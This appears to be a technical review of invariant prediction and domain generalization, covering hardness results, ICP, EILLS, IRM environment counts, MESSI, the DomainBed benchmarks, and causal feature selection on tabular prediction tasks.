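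The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a regression problem. A 3SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "$v_1$ or not $v_2$ or $v_5$", and the task is to make every clause true at once. Seven combinations of truth values satisfy each clause, and the proof creates one input variable for each combination. In the first environment, the inputs are uncorrelated, and regressing on any set of them gives coefficients of exactly 1. In the second, inputs that represent contradictory choices are correlated, which changes the coefficients. One extra input forces any invariant set to contain exactly one choice per clause. A puzzle with 9 clauses becomes a regression with 64 inputs, and each solution of the puzzle corresponds to exactly one invariant set.

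The problem is hard even with unlimited data, because it already supplies the exact covariances. A version of the result holds even when at most one invariant set exists. The problem also remains hard if we additionally require equal residual variances, or if we allow small errors. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a relative error below $d^{-\epsilon}$ on every problem, however small the fixed number $\epsilon>0$.

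This is a worst-case result, so particular datasets may be easy. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) construct random problems, again with as few as two environments, that exhaustive search can solve from a moderate number of examples but polynomial-time methods cannot. Their result depends on an assumption about the hardness of sparse recovery that they do not derive from a standard conjecture.

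### What this means for exact methods

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) introduced the best-known exact method, invariant causal prediction (ICP). ICP tests every set of variables for invariance and keeps only the variables that appear in every set that passes. The variables it keeps are all direct causes of the label with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

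This caution can discard useful predictors. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) describes a case where the causes are variables 1 and 3, but variables 1 and 2 also form an invariant set. ICP returns only variable 1 because it is the only variable in both sets, even though a model with just that variable is not invariant.

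ICP's usual tests can also miss a coefficient that changes between environments. In another of their examples, $Y=X_1+\text{noise}$ and $X_2$ is a noisy copy of $X_1$. The best coefficient on $X_2$ is 0.2 in one environment and 0.8 in the other, yet the residuals from the pooled fit have the same distribution in both. ICP therefore accepts $\{X_2\}$ as invariant. It also accepts $\{X_1\}$, and because the two sets have no variable in common, it returns the empty set.

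Environment invariant linear least squares (EILLS) instead aims for an invariant set that predicts well. It adds a penalty to the pooled squared error if, within any environment, the residual is correlated with a variable in the model. In a simulation in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (2023), the squared coefficient error of pooled least squares stayed near 4 however much data there was, while EILLS's error was about 0.1 at a sample size of 200 and kept falling as the sample grew.

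Both methods search all subsets. *Fast and robust invariant generalized linear models* (2025) points out that EILLS solves a separate optimisation problem for each subset, about a million for 20 variables and $10^{30}$ for 100. *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (2025) found that ICP's running time grew exponentially on networks of 3 to 20 variables. The hardness result implies that better programming cannot remove this growth in the worst case, unless P = NP.

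Zhang and colleagues use branch-and-bound, which can make many problems manageable by discarding whole groups of subsets that provably cannot beat the best set found so far. It also gives a proven limit on how far its answer can be from the optimum, but the running time still rises rapidly with the number of variables.

They also tried adding or removing one variable at a time, which was much faster and estimated the coefficients about as well in their simulations. *sHAIL-Causal* (2026) reports a simulation where a similar search fails, even with restarts, because an incomplete set of causes can look less invariant than no variables at all. In the example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, each varies alone, so a search that accepts only improvements in invariance never reaches the pair.

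### When small sets are enough

The method of Gu and colleagues avoids the full search by assuming that each invariant variable belongs to some invariant set of at most $k$ variables. All the invariant variables then have zero weight in the penalty. The assumption holds if the invariant variables fall into uncorrelated groups of at most $k$, or if nothing that influences the label, directly or indirectly, changes between environments. It also holds whenever $k$ is at least the number of invariant variables, but the method may then need as much computation as the full search.

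A second condition, which EILLS also needs, is that the coefficients change between environments for every set containing a variable that helps predict the noise in the invariant model. If both conditions hold and the distributions are known, a large enough $\gamma$ recovers the invariant coefficients exactly. *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Nonconvex Optimization* (2024) avoids the computational barrier by instead assuming that environments differ by shifts added to the variables. It proves that, under its identification conditions, every point its optimiser can converge to is a global optimum.

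The second condition can fail in simple problems. Suppose the training values of $a$ in the earlier example with $S$ and $U$ were 0.5 and 2. The best coefficient on $U$ alone would be 0.4 in both environments, so $U$ would have zero weight in the penalty and no value of $\gamma$ would remove it, even though its coefficient is −0.5 at $a=-1$. In a similar case, Zhang and colleagues found that EILLS often selected the unstable variable.

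Their own method also requires equal errors across environments, which would exclude $U$ because its errors are 0.8 and 0.2. But like V-REx, it can reject a stable variable when noise levels differ.

With $n$ examples per environment, Gu and colleagues bound the error in the invariant coefficients by a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,(\log n+k\log d)}{n}},$$

with probability at least $1-n^{-10}$, provided that $\gamma$ is suitable and the smallest variance in any direction of the inputs is not close to zero. For pooled least squares, the corresponding rate is $\sqrt{d/(n|\mathcal{E}|)}$, which improves with the number of environments. A further lasso penalty with equal weights extends the method to problems with more variables than examples.

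Estimated weights are never exactly zero, so in practice a very large $\gamma$ removes the invariant variables too. With two environments of 90 examples, noise of variance 1 and $k=1$, sampling error alone produces a weight of about 0.07. That is too few examples to distinguish the weights of 0 and 0.05 in the illustration.

### Stock returns and climate

Gu and colleagues tested the method by predicting the daily returns of two property companies, American Tower and Simon Property Group. The inputs were the returns of the other S&P 100 stocks on the same day and of all 100 on the day before. They used two periods of 100 days as training environments, chose $\gamma$ on the next 200 days, and tested on four later periods of 100 days. They repeated the analysis 100 times, each time with 90 random days from each training period.

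In the worst of the four test periods, the method explained on average 13.1% of the variance for American Tower and 4.8% for Simon Property. The best competitor for American Tower, a causal discovery method for time series, explained 5.1%. For Simon Property, all four competitors did worse than always predicting zero, and anchor regression did so for both stocks. These differences are large for a hard problem, but they concern only two stocks over one 800-day stretch.

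The second application was predicting air temperature, solar radiation and two measures of pressure around the world from the preceding seven days. The training environments were the years 1950 and 2000, with 2010 for choosing $\gamma$ and 2020 for testing. The method had the lowest error on all four tasks, but its error was only 2.5% to 3.4% below that of anchor regression, which came second each time. These gaps are smaller than the standard deviations over the 100 repetitions.

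The computation budget made little difference in either application. For $k=1$, 2 and 3, the variance explained was 13.5%, 13.1% and 12.9% for American Tower, and 3.6%, 4.8% and 5.1% for Simon Property. Perhaps few of these variables are invariant only in combination, or the training samples of 90 days for stocks and 300 for climate were too small to detect such combinations.

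## What more training environments remove and what they leave in

Adding environments can tighten the stability requirement, as can raising the penalty weight. If a feature has the same distribution given the label in five environments, it also does in any four of them. Adding a fifth environment can therefore remove features from the invariant set but can't add any. The same is true of representations on which one classifier is optimal in every environment.

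Increasing the penalty weight cannot replace adding another environment. The reversed colour rule has zero variation in training, so no penalty weight discourages it, but adding a single environment where colour fails half the time would expose it.

### How many environments a linear model needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, calculate how many environments IRM needs before it must discard unstable features. In their model the label $y$ is plus or minus 1, and environment $e$ generates stable features $z_c$ and unstable features $z_e$:

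$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

Only $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ depend on the environment. The learner has unlimited data from $E$ environments, and each input $x=f(z_c,z_e)$ preserves all these features. There are $d_e$ unstable features.

If $f$ and the representation are linear, there is a sharp threshold at $E = d_e$. When $E > d_e$, every representation that satisfies IRM's condition with a nonzero classifier excludes the unstable features, except in cases that have probability zero. When $E \le d_e$ and the vectors $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the condition, uses unstable features and gives a strictly lower training error than the best stable predictor. IRM minimises training error subject to its condition, so it selects the unstable solution.

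The threshold comes from counting dimensions. A weighted sum $p^\top z_e$ has the same best coefficient in every environment only if $p^\top\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$ is also the same in each. With one environment, every direction $p$ qualifies. Each additional environment typically removes one dimension, leaving a single direction after $d_e$ environments and none after $d_e+1$.

Suppose a model can use the earlier stable feature $S$ and two unstable features, $U_1$ and $U_2$, all with independent noise of variance 1. For label $+1$, the unstable features have means $(0.5, 1.5)$ in one training environment and $(1.5, 0.5)$ in the other. Neither is invariant alone, but $U_1+U_2$ has mean 2 in both environments. The score $S+U_1+U_2$ therefore satisfies IRM's condition, and its error is 0.042 in both environments, compared with 0.159 for $S$ alone. In an unseen environment where $U_1$ and $U_2$ both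 have mean $-1$ for label $+1$, the score's error is 0.718.

A third training environment with means $(0.5, 0.5)$ rules out this score, because the sum of the unstable features has mean 1 there, but one with means $(1, 1)$ rules out nothing. An additional environment rules out more scores only if it differs from the existing ones in a new direction.

The solution can leave out the stable feature. $U_1+U_2$ alone has a training error of 0.079, half that of $S$, and an error of 0.921 in the unseen environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a solution like this, which uses only unstable features, beats the stable predictor in every training environment where those features are informative enough.

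Arjovsky and colleagues had earlier given a sufficient number of environments, roughly $d-r+d/r$ for $d$ inputs and a representation with $r$ features. With 1,000 inputs, 10 stable features, 100 unstable ones, and a representation that keeps only the stable features, that is about 1,090 environments. The newer threshold is 101. Most image benchmarks have far fewer, and three training environments would rule out only two unstable dimensions. But a problem may have few such dimensions. The earlier example with $S$ and $U$ has one, so its two training environments are enough for IRM to discard $U$.

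### Why the count fails for flexible models

For non-linear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that appears invariant in training but behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor elsewhere. In the space of unstable features, they draw a ball around the centre of each class in each training environment. The representation outputs only the stable features inside these balls, and both stable and unstable features outside them.

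With 1,000 unstable features of variance 1, a training example's squared distance from its centre is about 1,000. If the ball around each centre has a squared radius of 1,500, fewer than one training example in ten trillion falls outside its ball. IRM's penalty is then almost zero, and no one could tell this predictor from the best stable one using a realistic sample.

If the centres move by one standard deviation in every unstable feature, the typical squared distance from the old centre becomes 2,000. Nearly every example then falls outside the ball, and the model uses the unstable features as an ordinarily trained model would. Their theorem also shows that if the training environments are similar enough, and a distant new environment reverses the unstable relationships strongly enough, the error exceeds 97.5% minus a small correction.

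Here an additional environment adds more balls instead of removing a dimension. Only environments that nearly cover the range of possibilities would rule out the construction, and ordinary training should do well on those too. Similar results hold for penalties on unequal errors, such as V-REx.

The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but not that gradient descent finds it. It is a strange rule for a network to learn, like the classifier that swaps cats and dogs when one pixel turns yellow. But there is some incentive to learn it, because using unstable features outside the balls reduces the training loss roughly in proportion to the probability of that region, while the penalty grows with the square of that probability. When the region is very small, the penalty exceeds the gain only if its weight is enormous.

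### Features that are invariant only in training

In *Bridging Domain Invariance and Diversity*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) divide features into three kinds. Domain-invariant features have the same distribution in all training and unseen environments. Spurious invariant features have the same distribution in all training environments but a different one in some unseen environment. Domain-variant features have different distributions across the training environments. The paper's error bound focuses on the spurious invariant features.

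The bound on the error in an unseen environment adds five terms. One is a weighted average of the training errors, and another accounts for differences between the environments' labelling rules. Two more depend on the domain-variant features: how far the training environments are from each other, and how far the unseen environment is from a reference set built around them. The remaining term covers the spurious invariant features $\phi$:

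$$\frac{LB}{3}\,\sup_{\hat h}\int \hat h(\phi)\,d\phi.$$

Here $L$ depends on the loss, and $B$ is the largest difference between the density of $\phi$ in training and its density in the unseen environment. The integral measures how strongly a classifier $\hat h$ can respond to $\phi$.

Matching feature distributions across the training environments can eliminate the two domain-variant terms but does not change the integral. Adding an environment can reduce the integral if a spurious invariant feature has a different distribution there, because the feature then becomes domain-variant and matching can remove it. If the new environment changes only features that already varied, the integral stays the same and the distance between training environments may grow.

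The bound is more useful as a guide than as a guarantee. Its definitions compare each feature's distribution across environments with all labels pooled. In the paper's example of a spurious invariant feature, cats are black and dogs are white in training, and the colours are swapped in the unseen environment. If cats and dogs are equally common, half the animals are black in both environments, so colour counts as domain-invariant. All five terms can be zero for a classifier that uses colour, even though it misclassifies every animal in the new environment. Requiring the domain-invariant features to have the same joint distribution everywhere would exclude this case, because colour and shape occur in new combinations. The integral can also be infinite if feature values are unbounded.

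Wang, Bai and colleagues assume, too, that the domain-invariant features determine the label completely, which rules out cases like $S$ and $U$.

They tested the effect of diversity with MixStyle, a method that imitates new environments by blending the style statistics of images from existing ones. They started with three real environments and added one or three synthetic ones without adding examples. On a collection of four digit datasets, average accuracy in the unseen environment rose from 62.3% to 71.9% with one synthetic environment and 78.1% with three. On PACS it rose from 75.1% to 77.0% and 79.3%, and on Office-Home only from 61.9% to 62.0% and 62.8%. The Office-Home result fits the theory if blending styles changes few of the features that matter there, but they did not measure which features changed.

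Combining MixStyle with feature matching gave a smaller gap between test and training error than either method alone in most of the plotted cases. PACS photographs were an exception. Matching widened the gap there and raised the training error considerably. The researchers suspect it removed information about the object categories.

### Information that only some environments share

*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* attributes this kind of loss to the number of environments. For a representation $Z$, label $Y$ and environment $D$, its analysis maximises

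$$I(Z;Y)-\lambda\sum_{i<j} I(Z;D\mid Y,\ D\in\{i,j\}).$$

The first term is the information about the label. Each term in the sum is zero only if $Z$ has the same distribution given the label in environments $i$ and $j$. A new environment adds a non-negative penalty for each pair it forms, so the maximum can't rise. The study concludes that, under exact invariance, the label information in the best representation can't rise either. This is correct if label proportions are equal across environments, since an invariant representation then carries the same amount of label information in each. But the lost information may be colour, which the method is meant to remove.

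The study illustrates the harmful case with four environments. In two of them, a feature $X_1$ equals the label and $X_2$ is noise. In the other two, $X_2$ equals the label and $X_1$ is noise. According to the proof, a representation that is invariant across all four must suppress at least one of these features.

This does not hold if the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The sum $X_1+X_2$ then has the same distribution given the label in all four environments. It is equally likely to be 2 or 0 when the label is +1, and −2 or 0 when the label is −1. A classifier that uses the sum and guesses when it is 0 is right 75% of the time. If the environments are equally common, no model that sees only $X_1$ and $X_2$ has a higher average accuracy, because when the features take the values 1 and −1, the label is +1 in two environments and −1 in the other two.

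In the example, a predictor that knew the environment would make no mistakes, so adapting to each environment can work better than seeking invariance. But the two features don't reveal the environment. If the input did, a flexible extractor could output the correct label in every environment, and that output would be invariant given the label. The example therefore shows the value of knowing the environment. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* makes a related case for modelling the environment when it affects the label directly. Requiring invariance given the label does sacrifice useful information when some environments have less informative inputs, as with the blurred camera.

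The study's method, MESSI, passes an image through a shared network and then through six small networks called experts. A router sets each expert's weight using the image but not its environment. For each expert, class and pair of environments $i$ and $j$, training penalises differences between the expert's features for that class in the two environments. The penalty's strength is $\sigma(4\rho_i)\,\sigma(4\rho_j)$, where $\rho_i$ is the average weight the router gives the expert for that class in environment $i$. Further loss terms favour confident routing, use of all experts and differences between their outputs.

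If $\sigma$ is the logistic function, as the notation suggests, the penalty's strength is 0.96 when an expert fully handles a class in both environments, 0.49 when it does so in only one, and 0.25 in neither. MESSI therefore relaxes invariance between subsets of environments but does not drop it.

MESSI averaged 66.2% across PACS, Office-Home, TerraIncognita and DomainNet (a larger collection with six image styles). The best earlier mixture-of-experts method with the same image network averaged 64.2%, and ordinary training of that network averaged 61.9%. Training MESSI took about 12 times as long as ordinary training of a standard ResNet-50.

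Tests on PACS only partly support the explanation. The same architecture scored 89.1% with no alignment and 87.1% when it aligned all pairs of environments equally. Alignment guided by the router scored 89.0% without the terms for confident and balanced routing, and 90.9% with them. Guided alignment alone therefore avoided the drop in accuracy from aligning all pairs equally, but it did not improve on no alignment. It did help when combined with the routing terms, since removing it from the full method lowered accuracy to 86.9%.

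A control that aligned randomly chosen pairs scored 87.0%, but it was almost identical to aligning every pair, with a correlation of 1.00 between their weights. The control therefore can't separate the effect of choosing the right pairs from the effect of aligning fewer pairs, although the study presents the score as evidence that the choice matters.

The most direct test of the argument used a version of Coloured MNIST that also rotates the digits. It varied the number of training environments but kept the total number of training images fixed. The comparison method was CORAL, which aligns all environments. The table shows percentage accuracy in an unseen environment where colour is uninformative.

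| Training environments | CORAL, weight 1 | CORAL, weight 500 | MESSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.8 | 50.8 | 50.8 |
| 9 | 72.0 | 64.9 | 75.3 |
| 17 | 69.4 | 59.8 | 73.5 |

Accuracy rises and then falls, and it falls further with the heavier penalty, so alignment probably contributes to the decline. But the experiment has no baseline with zero penalty. Each environment also has less than a fifth as many images when there are 17 environments as when there are three, which makes the estimated differences between environments noisier.

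The benchmark also lacks the structure that the explanation requires. Shape predicts the label equally well in every environment, so a representation that recognises digits at any angle satisfies global invariance. Only some environments share the remaining predictive information, which is mainly the colour rule and is useless in the test.

A test on wildlife photographs from 243 training cameras is closer to the intended setting. MESSI's average F1 score over species, which penalizes both missed animals and false alarms, was 33.2 on unseen cameras, versus 28.0 for the better of two other mixture-of-experts methods. It also led by 3.9 points on new images from the training cameras, so part of its advantage is unrelated to new environments.

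### How many environments and examples are enough

Another line of work treats each environment as a single observation of how environments vary. Wang, Wu and Zhang, in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, prove a lower bound that holds even with unlimited data from each of $E$ training environments. They consider $m$ possible inputs whose labels can differ between environments. The learner's aim is a classifier with low average error over environments drawn from the same random process. For the worst such process, the expected excess error of any learning algorithm is at least

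$$c\,\min\!\left(\frac{m-1}{Eh},\ \sqrt{\frac{m-1}{E}}\right),$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $h$ is a lower limit on how lopsided the labels are. The result requires $E$ to be at least the VC dimension of the classifiers, which must in turn be at least $m$. When $h$ is small, halving the excess error takes about four times as many environments.

More images per environment do not help, because each training environment gives an input only one label, however many copies of the input it contains. Suppose an input has label 1 in 55% of environments. A majority vote across the training environments, with ties broken at random, picks the less common label about 43% of the time with four environments, 16% with 100 and 2% with 400.

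Wang, Wu and Zhang attribute poor results on current benchmarks to this shortage of environments, since the image datasets in DomainBed have at most six. The bound doesn't establish this explanation for any particular dataset, because it concerns the worst case, its constant is unspecified, and real environments usually share more structure than independent choices of labels. In the simplified Coloured MNIST, two environments are enough to distinguish shape from colour.

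They also trained nine algorithms on 2 to 192 environments of Coloured MNIST, drawing the reliability of colour in each at random between 0% and 100%. Colour was uninformative in the test. These are the accuracies for three of the algorithms, with models selected by validation accuracy in the training environments.

| Training environments | Ordinary training | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 55.0% | 65.9% |
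| 10 | 72.3% | 66.9% | 72.3% |
| 192 | 74.4% | 72.9% | 74.4% |

CORAL shows no sign here of the decline seen in the MESSI experiment. These environments differ only in colour, and each new one adds a full set of images, so the total amount of data grows. Adding environments therefore does not always reduce an alignment method's accuracy.

After the first ten environments, ordinary training improves as much as CORAL does, even though it doesn't require invariance. This is probably because the average reliability of colour approaches 50% as environments are added. It typically differs from 50% by about 14 percentage points with four environments and by about 2 with 192. Colour then stops predicting the label in the pooled data, so minimising average error is enough to discard it. This would not happen if colour and label were correlated in the same direction in every training environment.

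The number of examples per environment is the subject of Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*. Zheng argues that the number needed falls as environments are added, down to a minimum that no number of environments removes. With the constants from one of the paper's illustrations and a target excess error of 0.1, the criterion is

$$N \ge \frac{921}{E}+50.$$

This gives 357 examples per environment with three environments and 142 with ten. But the derivation drops a positive term, so meeting the criterion does not bring the paper's bound down to 0.1. That would take about 710 examples per environment with three environments and 275 with ten.

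A more serious problem is that the proof assumes the best single classifier for the pooled data fits at least as well as a separate best classifier for each environment, when the reverse is true. For the reversing feature from the first section, separate classifiers have an error of 0.16, while the best single classifier averages 0.5, and more data does not close that gap. The criterion may still be useful when one classifier is close to optimal in every environment, but Zheng reports no experiments.

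Zheng also describes a 2026 result by Dwork and colleagues, an upper bound on error that improves with the number of environments. In another 2026 result that Zheng describes, Zheng and Teng find that, under certain conditions, a few environments can suffice if they differ enough from one another, which agrees with the linear analysis of IRM. Zheng's own bound for unseen environments includes a term for their distance from the training environments, and more examples from the same training environments do not reduce that term.

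## Tests on image benchmarks and tabular data

Discarding an informative feature helps only if the feature would have caused the model to make wrong predictions in the new environment. Coloured MNIST and the worked examples were designed to meet this condition. Datasets collected for other purposes may not meet it, and on most of them researchers have found ordinary training hard to beat.

### DomainBed and later image comparisons

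By 2020 researchers had published more than thirty methods for generalizing to new environments, but had tested them with different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare methods under equal conditions. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* reports results for ordinary training and eight alternatives on seven image datasets, with three rules for selecting among trained models. The two researchers left out each environment in turn, tried 20 random settings per method, and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives the average accuracy over the seven datasets, in percent, for six of the methods. MMD, like CORAL and DANN, matches feature distributions across environments.

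| Method | Selected by pooled validation | Selected by leaving out a training environment | Selected with test-environment data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |

Under each selection rule, no method's average accuracy beat that of ordinary training by more than one point. The last column uses labels that a modeller would not have, so it indicates what better selection might achieve. In that column, IRM has a slightly higher average than ordinary training, but only because of Coloured MNIST, where it scored 70.2% against 58.5%. Over the other six datasets, IRM averaged about 69.0%, against 70.7% for ordinary training.

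The baseline beat the best published result on all four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them, including Office-Home (67.5% against 65.5%). They credit a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation, which for the photographs and drawings meant random crops, flips, colour changes and occasional conversion to greyscale. They also describe augmentation as a way of removing features, since training on recoloured copies of a picture with the same label makes a network less likely to rely on colour. Ordinary training in DomainBed therefore already included some invariance, chosen by people who knew which features should not affect the label. In the experiments, learning further invariance from the environments added little.

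These results are six years old, but recent papers describe a similar picture. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that alignment, invariant prediction and augmentation methods still do not consistently beat ordinary training in fair comparisons. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) write in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* that ordinary training frequently beats invariant predictors on realistic benchmarks. Some newer methods do better, including MESSI from the previous section.

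Vuong and colleagues find large improvements from ensembles, which combine several networks or average one network's weights over the course of training. Their explanation is that a good representation must keep everything the input reveals about the stable features. If $g_c(X)$ stands for those features and $g(X)$ for the learned representation, the condition is

$$I(g(X);\,g_c(X)) = I(X;\,g_c(X)).$$

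An alignment penalty can violate this condition by discarding stable features along with unstable ones. An ensemble may retain a stable feature that a single network would miss. Their model assumes that the stable features are fully informative, which rules out cases like the two-feature example.

### Sixteen prediction tasks with tabular data

In a table, each feature has a name, so people can use what they know about the subject to choose the stable ones. Causal theory suggests choosing the causes of the label. If the mechanism that produces the label stays the same and the data include all the label's direct causes, a model of that mechanism has the lowest worst-case error under arbitrarily large changes to the inputs.

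Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this advice on 16 classification tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the label and it is hard to argue that the label affects the feature. A wider set of "arguably causal" features also included those that both affect the label and are affected by it, and those that plausibly affect the label but may not. When the label was income, the causal features were age, gender, race and place of birth. Education and occupation were only arguably causal, because income also affects access to both.

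| Task | Environment left out | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Voting | Southern United States | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Unemployment | People without a high school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Hypertension | Overweight and obese people | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Hospital mortality | Patients insured by Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

The study compared about 42,000 models, including boosted trees, neural networks and methods designed to generalize to new environments, with settings selected by validation accuracy in the training environments. In all 16 tasks, models using all features had the highest accuracy both inside and outside those environments, within the margin of error. Models using the arguably causal features came second, and those using only the causal features came last.

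Using fewer features did not reduce the drop in accuracy either. In seven tasks the drop was significantly smaller with all features than with only the causal ones. The causal features had the smaller drop only for hospital mortality, and only because the model predicted the majority label, much as a constant predictor is perfectly invariant. In seven tasks the causal models did little more than predict the majority label.

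This weakness makes the comparison harder to interpret because the causal sets differ from the full sets in both causal status and the amount of information they contain. Four facts about a person would predict income poorly even if their relationship to income never changed. The results show that selecting features this way sacrifices too much accuracy, but they are weaker evidence that causal relationships are no more stable than others.

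Features that are effects of the label, such as high blood pressure and high cholesterol in the diabetes task, gave more surprising results. Five tasks had such features. When used alone, they predicted about as well as a constant inside the training environments in all five tasks, and did extremely badly outside them in two. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environment in all five. Predicting poorly alone is therefore a poor reason to drop a feature from a larger model.

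Nastl and Hardt also ran IRM, V-REx and three other causal methods on the eight tasks with enough training environments. None improved on a standard model restricted to the arguably causal features. Automatic searches for causes usually found none; ICP returned any in only one of six tasks. To check their own classification of features, they removed causal features one at a time and tried 500 random subsets per task, training another 460,000 models. A subset clearly beat the full set in only one task, ASSISTments, where the models predicted whether students in new schools would solve a problem at the first attempt.

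All the subsets that did so lacked the same feature, the skill that the problem tests, such as rounding. Removing this feature helped even though it is one of the clearest causes in the study, since the skill almost certainly affects whether the student succeeds. Nastl and Hardt do not explain the result. It may be that schools assign different skills, so some skills in the test data were rare in the training data.

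To explain why using all features works so well, they argue that if the environments are positive reweightings of one another, the best classifier for one is the best for all. This is correct if the weights depend only on the inputs, because the label then has the same probability given the inputs in every environment. The full feature set is then invariant, in the sense that the same predictor is best everywhere, and removing features gains nothing. The claim fails if the weights can also depend on the label. In Coloured MNIST, for example, the test data are a positive reweighting of the training data that gives more weight to images whose colour contradicts the label, which reverses the best use of colour.

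### Causes that shift and other features that do not

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the causal features in these datasets were often unstable. They examined the three tasks where causal models did worst relative to models with all features, using Nastl and Hardt's measurements of how each feature's relation to the label changed between environments. Many causal features, including race and place of birth in the income task, were among those whose relation to the label changed most. For many features outside the causal and arguably causal sets, it hardly changed. Models with all features could therefore use stable information that the causal models lacked.

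Machlanski and colleagues attribute this to misclassified features or unmeasured common causes. Nastl and Hardt suggest instead that causal effects themselves vary from place to place. For example, smaller classes improved teaching results much more in Tennessee than in California. Under either explanation, the theory's assumptions fail in these datasets, but the two groups draw different conclusions. Nastl and Hardt think that advocates of causal methods should now produce real datasets where the methods work. Machlanski and colleagues think that researchers should have checked whether the causal features were stable before treating them as such.

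They also construct a case where the small set wins. The label is

$$y = ax + s\,b^\top r + \text{noise},$$

where $x$ is the causal feature, $r$ is a list of other features, and $s$ is 1 in training. At $s=1$ in the test the model with all features is better, and at $s=-1$ the model with only $x$ is. Although they call $r$ non-causal, it helps to generate $y$, so the example really concerns stability.

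Suppose the features are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1. The full model learns the coefficients for $s=1$, so its squared error in the test is $1+(1-s)^2B$, where $B$ is the sum of the squared entries of $b$. The model with only $x$ has a squared error of $1+s^2B$. Dropping $r$ therefore reduces the test error when $s$ is below one half, which means the relationship has to lose more than half its strength but doesn't have to reverse. Many of the non-causal relationships in the three tasks had barely weakened.

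### What a benchmark needs to test

On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training environments are also more accurate in new ones. Miller and colleagues documented this pattern, known as "accuracy on the line", in 2021. Zaveri, for example, measured a rank correlation of 0.941 on Office-Home. If unstable features often reversed, the models that used them most would do well in the training environments and badly in new ones, and the correlation would weaken or turn negative.

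Salaudeen and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that a dataset can test whether a method has found the stable features only if the unstable features' correlation with the label reverses in the new environment, or their signal becomes sufficiently weak relative to noise. Otherwise a model that uses the unstable features can rank first, even though the benchmark is supposed to expose that behaviour. The paper shows that benchmarks that meet this condition do not have a strong positive correlation between accuracy in the training environments and accuracy in the new one.

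In the two-feature example, the 1:1 score has the lowest average error in training of the three models compared, followed by the 2:1 score and then the stable feature alone. The order is the same in a new environment with $a=1$, so a benchmark built on that environment would count against invariance. The order reverses in an environment with $a=-1$.

A benchmark with a strong positive correlation may still be suitable, however, because the correlation also depends on which models are compared. Suppose every model uses the 1:1 score, but some add irrelevant noise to it. With noise of variance 2, the average training error rises from 0.091 to 0.166, and the error in a new environment with $a=0.2$ rises from 0.198 to 0.274. Both errors increase with the noise, so accuracy is on the line. Yet a model that used only the stable feature would have an error of 0.159 in the new environment, lower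 than any of these models. The correlation is informative only if some of the models rely on the stable features much more than others.

DomainBed gives some support to the criticism. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in all their datasets except Coloured MNIST, the environment changes how the images look but probably not their labels. Coloured MNIST was also where IRM had its large advantage when they selected models using test data. This agrees with the condition, but a single artificial dataset cannot show that IRM would help with natural reversals.

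Reversals can happen in practice. Nastl and Hardt describe a project that used hospital records to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. In these records, patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals sent them to intensive care. A model trained on the records could treat asthma as a sign of low risk and recommend home treatment, where asthmatic patients would not get the intensive care that had lowered their death rate. A benchmark that divided the same records by hospital would probably not reveal this danger, since the admission policy was common across hospitals.

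### Four features that transferred better than 33

Schweitzer, Danilchenko and Stulman (2026), in *Passive Reconnaissance of Routing-Layer Defenses in OLSR-Based MANETs using ML*, report a case where a small set of features clearly did better than a larger one. They classified simulated wireless networks into two types using 33 traffic statistics. The devices were stationary in one environment and moving in the other. The table shows accuracy in the environment not used for training.

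| Features | Trained on still devices, tested on moving | Trained on moving devices, tested on still |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.746 |
| 4 | 0.864 | 0.859 |
| 9 | 0.709 | 0.853 |
| 33 | 0.672 | 0.843 |

Reducing the set to four features raised accuracy by 0.192 in one direction and by 0.016 in the other. Inside the training environments, the four features reached 88.0% and 90.1%, slightly below the 88.7% and 91.0% reached by the best models built from larger sets of transformed statistics.

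Much of the drop in accuracy came from six statistics on delays and their variability. The average delay, for instance, separated the two types of network by 1.11 standard deviations when devices stood still but only 0.21 when they moved, a far larger loss of strength than the one-half threshold in the linear example. Removing all six statistics raised accuracy on moving devices from 0.664 to 0.795, while removing six random features from outside both groups barely changed it. When the model was trained on moving devices and tested on stationary ones, removing the six statistics made no difference, presumably because the model relied on them very little.

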